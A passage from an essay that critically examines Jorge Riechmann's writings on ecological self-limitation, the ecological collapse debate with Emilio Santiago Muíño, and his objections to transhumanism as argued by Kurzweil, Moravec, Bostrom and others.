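Riechmann has a harder time answering the charge that he wants too much control. To measure the biosphere, divide it fairly and manage demand across whole economies, people would need some of the confidence in their own powers that he dislikes in engineers. In *¿Podemos controlar nuestro destino?*, Riechmann (2018) quotes the British philosopher John Gray, who finds it absurd to think humans could become wise stewards of the planet. Riechmann concedes much of this and recommends "adaptive management",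 in which people act cautiously, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. This is a reasonable reply, and leaving a forest alone also takes less knowledge than building a biosphere on Mars.

He also warns that a government could impose limits brutally, and that a sustainable society might be "ecofascist" or oppress women. Ecological principles therefore need to be combined with liberty, equality and solidarity. He wants democratic authorities to manage demand. But a majority that votes to ration meat limits the minority who voted against it as well as itself. This is true of all democratic law, so it isn't a particular objection to Riechmann, but the term "self-limitation" makes the process sound gentler than it would be.

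Democracy does not settle every question about limits, because future generations, foreigners and animals have no vote. Population is the most delicate case. Riechmann exclaims in the appendix that a just world should perhaps hold more whales, more elephants and fewer human beings, but he does not say how the human population would shrink. Birth rates have fallen in most countries without coercion, and he should have said that he did not want coercion either.

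### Can societies limit themselves at all?

Riechmann said in 2003 that staying on Earth and within its limits was "entirely feasible" because it broke no law of nature. Fifteen years later he said that humanity could not control capitalism and technoscience.

In the 2018 article, Riechmann compares humanity to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He thinks capitalism and technoscience have become "structures without a subject", which nobody directs, so removing a corrupt elite would not solve the problem. A company that stops growing loses out to one that keeps growing, however modest its owner's tastes. An engineer who declines to build something expects a competitor to build it. Riechmann adds the arms race and the quickening pace of life, and argues that these processes reinforce one another. A worldwide revolution might stop them,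 but he thinks it is wishful thinking to expect one in time.

The two positions are compatible, because something can be physically possible and politically out of reach. But the change weakens the lecture's all-or-nothing wager, which assumed that a safe alternative to space was available. If societies cannot bring themselves to take that alternative, both options are unlikely to succeed. Self-limitation is still the better option, because even partial success does some good. A country that cuts its emissions by 40% instead of 80% has still prevented some warming, while a Mars colony that is 40% self-sufficient cannot survive without the Earth.

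Riechmann now argues similarly that our lack of control does not mean we should sit and wait. He uses the image of the *Titanic* to recommend a dual strategy. People should steer the sinking ship to make rescue easier, while building more lifeboats and organising the cooperation that will reduce suffering.

Riechmann may also have given up too soon. Governments can ban a chemical without controlling all of capitalism. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the substances that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies profited from them. Replacing fossil fuels is far harder, since whole economies run on them, but the example shows that restraint is sometimes possible despite competition. Riechmann himself mentions in a note that the Russian Revolution and the free-market turn of the 1980s were deliberate changes with worldwide effects.

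### The quarrel over collapse

Riechmann's tone is darker still in *Sobre ambientalismos de lujo y ecologismos de emergencia* (2025), where he writes that societies are sliding rapidly towards ecosocial collapse. He cites a 2023 report which found that five parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and warm-water coral reefs, were close to tipping points. He also says that the world's vertebrate populations fell by 73% between 1970 and 2020. That figure is the average decline across monitored populations, so it does not mean that 73% of the animals have gone.

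This is good evidence of ecological damage, but weaker evidence that societies will fall apart. To support the second claim, Riechmann cites the British activist Roger Hallam, who considers it obvious that Western political regimes will collapse at two degrees of warming. This is not obvious, because rich states have survived world wars and depressions, and Hallam's historical comparisons with France and Russia don't show how such states would cope with heat and crop failures.

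Emilio Santiago Muíño, the best-known Spanish critic of such predictions, is a former collaborator of Riechmann's. They wrote *Ecosocialismo descalzo* (2018) with two others, and Riechmann quotes him at length in the article on control. In 2023 Santiago published *Contra el mito del colapso ecológico* ("Against the myth of ecological collapse"). Chávez (2024) summarises Riechmann's reply to the book in *A propósito de 'Contra el mito del colapso ecológico'*, so the account of Santiago's case there comes from an opponent. Santiago finds "collapse" too vague to be useful and proposes using it only for failed states. He accuses the "collapsists" of determinism and of abusing the idea of a system. He also fears that they will cause a movement that could change society to retreat into small local projects.

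Riechmann replied that the title was irresponsible, because ecosystems are already collapsing and many people read only titles. He said that equating collapse with a failed state makes sense only for those who enjoy the privileges of neocolonial domination. He denied that thermodynamics dictates the future, and argued that most social science suffers from too little systems thinking rather than too much. He also argued that clever messages could not overcome the forces that drive the economy. Chávez reports that Riechmann ended by hoping Santiago's optimism would prove justified.

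Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. It can mean the loss of ecosystems, which has begun on many coral reefs, or the failure of states, which most countries are nowhere near. In 2025, Riechmann partly admitted that the disagreement is about wording when he told readers who dislike "collapse" to call it "crumbling".

The remaining disagreement is factual, and the evidence supports Santiago's caution. In 2021 Riechmann relied on the physicist Antonio Turiel's dates for peak production, which were 2014 for coal and 2018 for all kinds of oil. Production of both has since reached new highs. That is bad for the climate, but it is evidence against the idea that a fuel shortage will soon bring down industrial society. Riechmann also plays down past environmental victories, recalling that factories dealt with acid rain by building taller chimneys. They did at first, but power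 stations later filtered their smoke or changed fuels, and Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80% since 1990.

Riechmann also cannot easily dismiss Santiago's worry about politics. Local groups can build some of the lifeboats, but they cannot ration minerals across a continent or tax carbon and share out the proceeds. Those measures need a working state, so anyone who wants Riechmann's programme has good reason to keep such states going.

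## How did the book's themes become a critique of transhumanism?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Riechmann wrote a long article about it in 2016, but in the Lanzarote lecture of 2003 he had already described most of what he opposes. He spoke there of an urge to leave the human condition in two directions, towards the extraterrestrial and towards the "transhuman".

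### From better bodies to no bodies

Riechmann tells a story from the early 1950s, when the journalist Robert Jungk heard an American air force instructor tell cadets that human beings had serious construction faults, given what aviation would soon demand of them. Eighty cadets wrote this down. Riechmann keeps returning to the phrase "construction faults" because he thinks later writers kept trying to correct these faults.

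Brian Stableford, a British science fiction writer, proposed some of the strangest corrections to the human body in *Future Man* (1984). He imagined people who could digest wood or insect shells, and people with gills who would carry on human knowledge after a nuclear war. Space dwellers would have bodies they could seal and a second pair of hands instead of feet. Soldiers would have scaly, lead-based skin and no genitals. Riechmann expects the objection that serious scientists think differently, and answers that the Princeton biologist Lee Silver foresaw much the same with more restraint. That answer is hasty, because a parent might want a child who resists cancer and still find Stableford's soldiers appalling.

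Robert Jastrow, who founded a NASA research institute, wanted to do away with the biological body. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) he imagined a scientist who copies his mind into a computer, which then becomes his body. Riechmann calls this "semi-personal" immortality. He does not explain the adjective, but it points to a serious problem. If the computer held a copy of Jastrow's mind while Jastrow was still alive, there would be two of him, and the biological one would still die.

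In *Mind Children* (1988), the leading roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines would outgrow us as children do, while we, their elderly parents, quietly disappeared. Riechmann is struck most by the remark that little would be lost when the machines took over, and treats it as a value judgement. Riechmann's quotation stops there, but Moravec went on to say that the machines could remember almost everything about us. He meant that they would preserve what we were, which doesn't answer people who would rather not disappear.

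In the 1990s, Californian enthusiasts for such ideas called themselves Extropians and hoped to run a person's "brain program" on one computer after another for ever. Riechmann derives their name from "entropy" and "extrapolation", but its inventors meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. That meaning would have suited his argument better, because he treats entropy as another name for death.

### The frontier creature

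Riechmann sets his "frontier creature" against Bruce Mazlish's view that we are animal, god and machine all at once. Riechmann means that none of the three words is enough for beings who have both bodies and minds, and both nature and culture, though he does not deny that people are biologically animals. He answers the dream of the superman with the phrase "we are all disabled".

This describes human life well, but it is a poor argument against changing it. If we are all disabled, we have good reason to want hearing aids and pacemakers. Someone with an electronic implant in her ear lives on the frontier between organism and machine more obviously than most people. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway, whom Riechmann mentions in a footnote, defended the cyborg because it is this kind of hybrid. A frontier creature might therefore welcome some of the technology Riechmann wants to keep out.

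Riechmann argues better against John Zerzan's wish to return to life before language than against Jastrow and Moravec. Zerzan contrasts "domestication" with "authenticity", which he thinks people can recover only by dissolving civilisation completely. Riechmann replies that such an ideal is either something to contemplate from afar or a reason to destroy everything that human life rests on. These objections concern what is possible and who would be harmed, so they would hold whatever Zerzan's motives were. Against Jastrow and Moravec, Riechmann relies much more on the diagnosis that they are running away.

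### When does 8 become 80?

Opponents may say that anyone who accepts a heart transplant cannot object to altering the human germline, the genes people pass on to their descendants. Riechmann calls this the "8 or 80, it's all the same" argument, after a Spanish idiom. By the same reasoning, anyone who eats cabbage, which farmers bred over centuries, must also accept oilseed rape engineered by a company to survive its own weedkiller. He answers that a person can hope to reach 80 in fair health without wanting to live to 800, so a boundary may be real even if nobody can draw it exactly.

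He is right, as a matter of logic, that accepting some technology does not commit people to accepting all of it. No single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, but heaps exist. Governments likewise set speed limits, although driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50.

However, it does not tell anyone where to stop. Riechmann more or less admits this when he says a sense of measure cannot usually be turned into a formula. The distinction between healing and enhancement does not provide a clear limit, because he approves of vaccines, which give healthy people a resistance they did not have. Heritability separates heart transplants from germline modification more clearly, because a surgeon's mistake ends with the patient, whereas a mistake in the germline may pass to grandchildren. That is a good reason for caution, but it would weaken if the technique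 became safe, and it would hardly apply to parents who wanted to spare their descendants a fatal inherited disease.

Heritability also does not explain what is wrong with living to 800, which might not require changing anyone's genes. To object to such a lifespan, Riechmann needs his claim that people flourish by accepting finitude. His two best-known examples therefore depend on different reasons, and neither reason settles intermediate cases, such as a drug that let people live to 120.

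### The new gnosticism

Riechmann (2016), in *¿Triunfará el nuevo gnosticismo?*, traces the flight from the human condition back to the Gnostics of the Roman Empire, who believed that a clumsy or wicked lesser god had made the material world. They believed the soul was a divine spark locked in the body, and that secret knowledge, or *gnosis*, could free it. Following Hans Jonas and John Gray, Riechmann argues that the dominant outlook of the modern West has much in common with this belief, because people now expect science and technology to free the mind from biological matter.

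Riechmann finds an early version of the ambition to redesign life in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, written in the 1620s. On Bacon's imaginary island, researchers make animals larger or smaller and create new species, knowing in advance what each mixture will produce. Riechmann sees the same ambition in synthetic biology, whose practitioners try to design living things with predictable properties, as an engineer designs a device. He considers the promise of immortality central to the new gnosticism. His main example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "Singularity", an explosive growth of knowledge that will let people stop being biological organisms.

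The comparison suits Kurzweil and Jastrow, who want to leave the body behind. It suits genetic engineers much less, because those who repair faulty genes want the body to work better. A biologist who makes yeast produce a medicine is not trying to escape anything. A person can also believe a computer could run a mind without believing that matter is evil, since computers are made of matter too.

Riechmann next takes an argument from Franz Hinkelammert, a German-born thinker who worked in Costa Rica. Hinkelammert held that impossible ideals, such as perfect competition or a perfectly planned economy, can inspire people but become destructive when people treat them as targets to approach step by step. Riechmann concludes that improving health is a possible goal and immortality an impossible one. But getting closer to an impossible goal can be worthwhile. Doctors will never abolish all disease,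 but each disease they abolish is a gain. The harm Hinkelammert warned about comes when someone sacrifices living people to the final goal.

Riechmann has such sacrifices in mind when he discusses genetic manipulation. He recalls that remaking the species was the aim or pretext of the worst massacres of the twentieth century, and he sees a "new eugenics" in transhumanism. Its defenders answer that parents would choose freely, without state compulsion. In reply, Riechmann quotes the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez, who asks whether a "genetic supermarket" might still divide people into superior and inferior.

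Some argue that parents who refused to enhance their children would put them at a disadvantage. Riechmann replies that an army without mustard gas is also at a disadvantage. His reply works for height, since nobody gains an advantage if everyone grows ten centimetres, but not for resistance to malaria, which helps a child even if every other child has it.

He also asks what would count as an improved organism. In 1999, researchers altered aspens to grow faster and contain less lignin, which paper makers have to remove from wood. Their colleagues called these "better trees". Riechmann contrasts them with the sick trees that the American ecologist Aldo Leopold described on his land. Raccoons hid from hunters under a maple whose roots a fungus had weakened, and grouse sheltered in fallen oaks. A diseased tree may therefore be good for a forest, which shows that "better" always means better for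 someone or something. This is less of a problem in medicine, where the patient can usually say whether a change would be better for her.

### A moratorium, and a vaccine

Riechmann would like societies to choose good technologies and reject bad ones. To do this, he says, they would have to exclude technologies that carry unbounded global risks. They would also need a real democracy, with strong representation for future generations and other species, and citizens capable of deciding well. He calls this "pure fantasy" under present-day capitalism. He wants a moratorium until societies have overcome capitalism and spent a couple of generations building the right conditions for making the choice.

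Riechmann has evidence that companies and regulators are careless. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. By his account, only about 3% of American federal spending on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, went to studying the dangers of new nanomaterials. A Colombian specialist he quotes was alarmed that builders might put carbon nanotubes into road surfaces despite the lessons of asbestos.

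But the moratorium conflicts with his own examples. In the same article, Riechmann celebrates the Ebola vaccine tested in 2014 and 2015, which researchers had genetically engineered by putting an Ebola gene into a livestock virus. The later messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 used a form of nanotechnology, tiny fatty particles, to reach people's cells. He could exempt medicine, but then someone would have to separate good uses from bad ones under capitalism, which he says cannot be done. Regulators nevertheless made that judgment about these vaccines, and made it well.

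Riechmann's tests for judging technology also give conflicting results. Copying a mind into a computer is the clearest rejection of finitude, but if it is impossible, the attempt mostly wastes money. An engineered microbe could kill millions, though its maker may have no wish to transcend human limits, so people who want to prevent disasters should worry about the microbe first.

Riechmann had made much of this argument before 2016. He notes that he had discussed the new eugenics at several points in the Mars book, and he took the passage on trees from another 2004 text. The article adds the Gnostic ancestry, the moratorium and Hinkelammert's critique of utopias. It is also more pessimistic about industry. In 2003 he thought an industrial society could run on sunlight, but by 2016 he guessed that only modernised subsistence economies, with renewable energy and intermediate technologies, could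 last. He still praised anaesthesia, the bicycle and the washing machine.

### The case for enhancement

Vaccari's *Por qué no soy transhumanista* sets out, in order to attack it, the case made by Nick Bostrom, the best-known philosophical defender of transhumanism. Bostrom argues that most people could become posthuman in some way that would be good for them. He thinks that if we examine our values, we will find some that we could fully realise only with greater capacities than we have. Someone who loves learning languages, for example, could use another two hundred years. Bostrom adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and that delay is harmful because 150,000 people die every day.

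Russell Blackford defends a smaller claim, that the essential idea of transhumanism stands as long as people, on reflection, value greater human capacities and have a realistic prospect of achieving them through technology. This version does not require immortality, minds stored in computers, a journey to Mars, or hatred of the body. Supporters of the Transhumanist Declaration, part of which appears in Spanish in *Desafíos del transhumanismo a la filosofía, a la ética* (2025), even share some of Riechmann's concerns. They want policymakers to take risks and future generations seriously, and they care about the welfare of all sentient beings, including animals.

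Riechmann's diagnosis is a weak objection to Blackford's version of transhumanism. A wish to escape death may explain why someone works on an anti-ageing drug, but it does not show that the drug will fail or do harm. Someone who gets vaccinated out of terror is as well protected as someone who does so calmly. Motives matter when they distort judgement, for instance by leading investors to believe in an ineffective treatment, but to show that this has happened, a critic must first show that the treatment is ineffective.

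Vaccari has objections that do not depend on motives. He asks why anyone who cares about human welfare should start with advanced technology when 40,000 children a day die of hunger and preventable disease. The figure is out of date, since about 13,000 children under five now die each day from all causes, but the question is still a good one. Riechmann similarly compares the pursuit of immortality to filling in a football coupon while the house burns down. This argument about priorities is weaker wherever a society can afford both clean water and research on ageing.

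Vaccari also points out that greater capacities do not guarantee better lives. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who could have used her unusual empathy to become a fine social worker but uses it to swindle pensioners. Education does not guarantee better lives either, yet few people oppose schools because some pupils later use what they learn to commit fraud. Vaccari's point is still a reason to judge enhancements one at a time.

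Diéguez, whom Riechmann treats as an ally, has ended up close to this position, though he accepts more enhancement than Riechmann does. In Telos' *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* (2025), he dismisses eternal life as science fiction but accepts longer and enhanced lives, provided that everyone can share in them and that regulation protects people's rights.

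### Prediction and prophecy

In *Miseria del transhumanismo*, Bengoetxea (2025) criticises transhumanists for what they predict rather than for what they want to escape. He adapts an argument that the philosopher of science Karl Popper used against Marx. Popper distinguished scientific laws, which always hold, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge shapes it and anyone who knew tomorrow's discoveries would already have made them.

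Kurzweil bases his prediction of a Singularity around 2045 partly on Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. Bengoetxea replies that this is a trend, not a law. Gordon Moore's own predictions support him, since Moore forecast a doubling every year in 1965 and changed it to every two years in 1975. Bengoetxea adds that no algorithm can solve certain problems, that small errors grow quickly in complex systems, and that nothing on Earth can grow exponentially forever. Better computers also need mines and a lot of capital, which recalls the worry about materials that Riechmann raised at El Escorial.

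These are good reasons to distrust Kurzweil's date, but they do not rule out machines overtaking people before exponential growth ends. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Machines are therefore already helping to design better machines, though this does not prove that a Singularity will follow.

Max More, a founder of the Extropians, says transhumanists make no specific predictions and rely only on a general expectation that technology will continue to advance. Bengoetxea answers that any movement could say the same, and that a doctrine that predicts nothing offers little knowledge. But people can recommend a goal without predicting that anyone will reach it, as campaigners against poverty do. Bengoetxea's critique is effective against Kurzweil but largely does not apply to Blackford.

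Popper's argument is also a problem for Riechmann, because if nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can be sure that very long lives will always be impossible. In the lecture, Riechmann had quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we imagine the world continuing in a straight line when its path curves. He was less cautious in 2016, when he called copying a mind into a computer a dangerous fantasy.

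In the same article, Riechmann listed artificial intelligence as an unacceptable risk, alongside nuclear war and extreme climate change. The two judgements are compatible, because a machine can be dangerous without containing anybody's mind. He took the list from a report by the Global Challenges Foundation and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded and directed.
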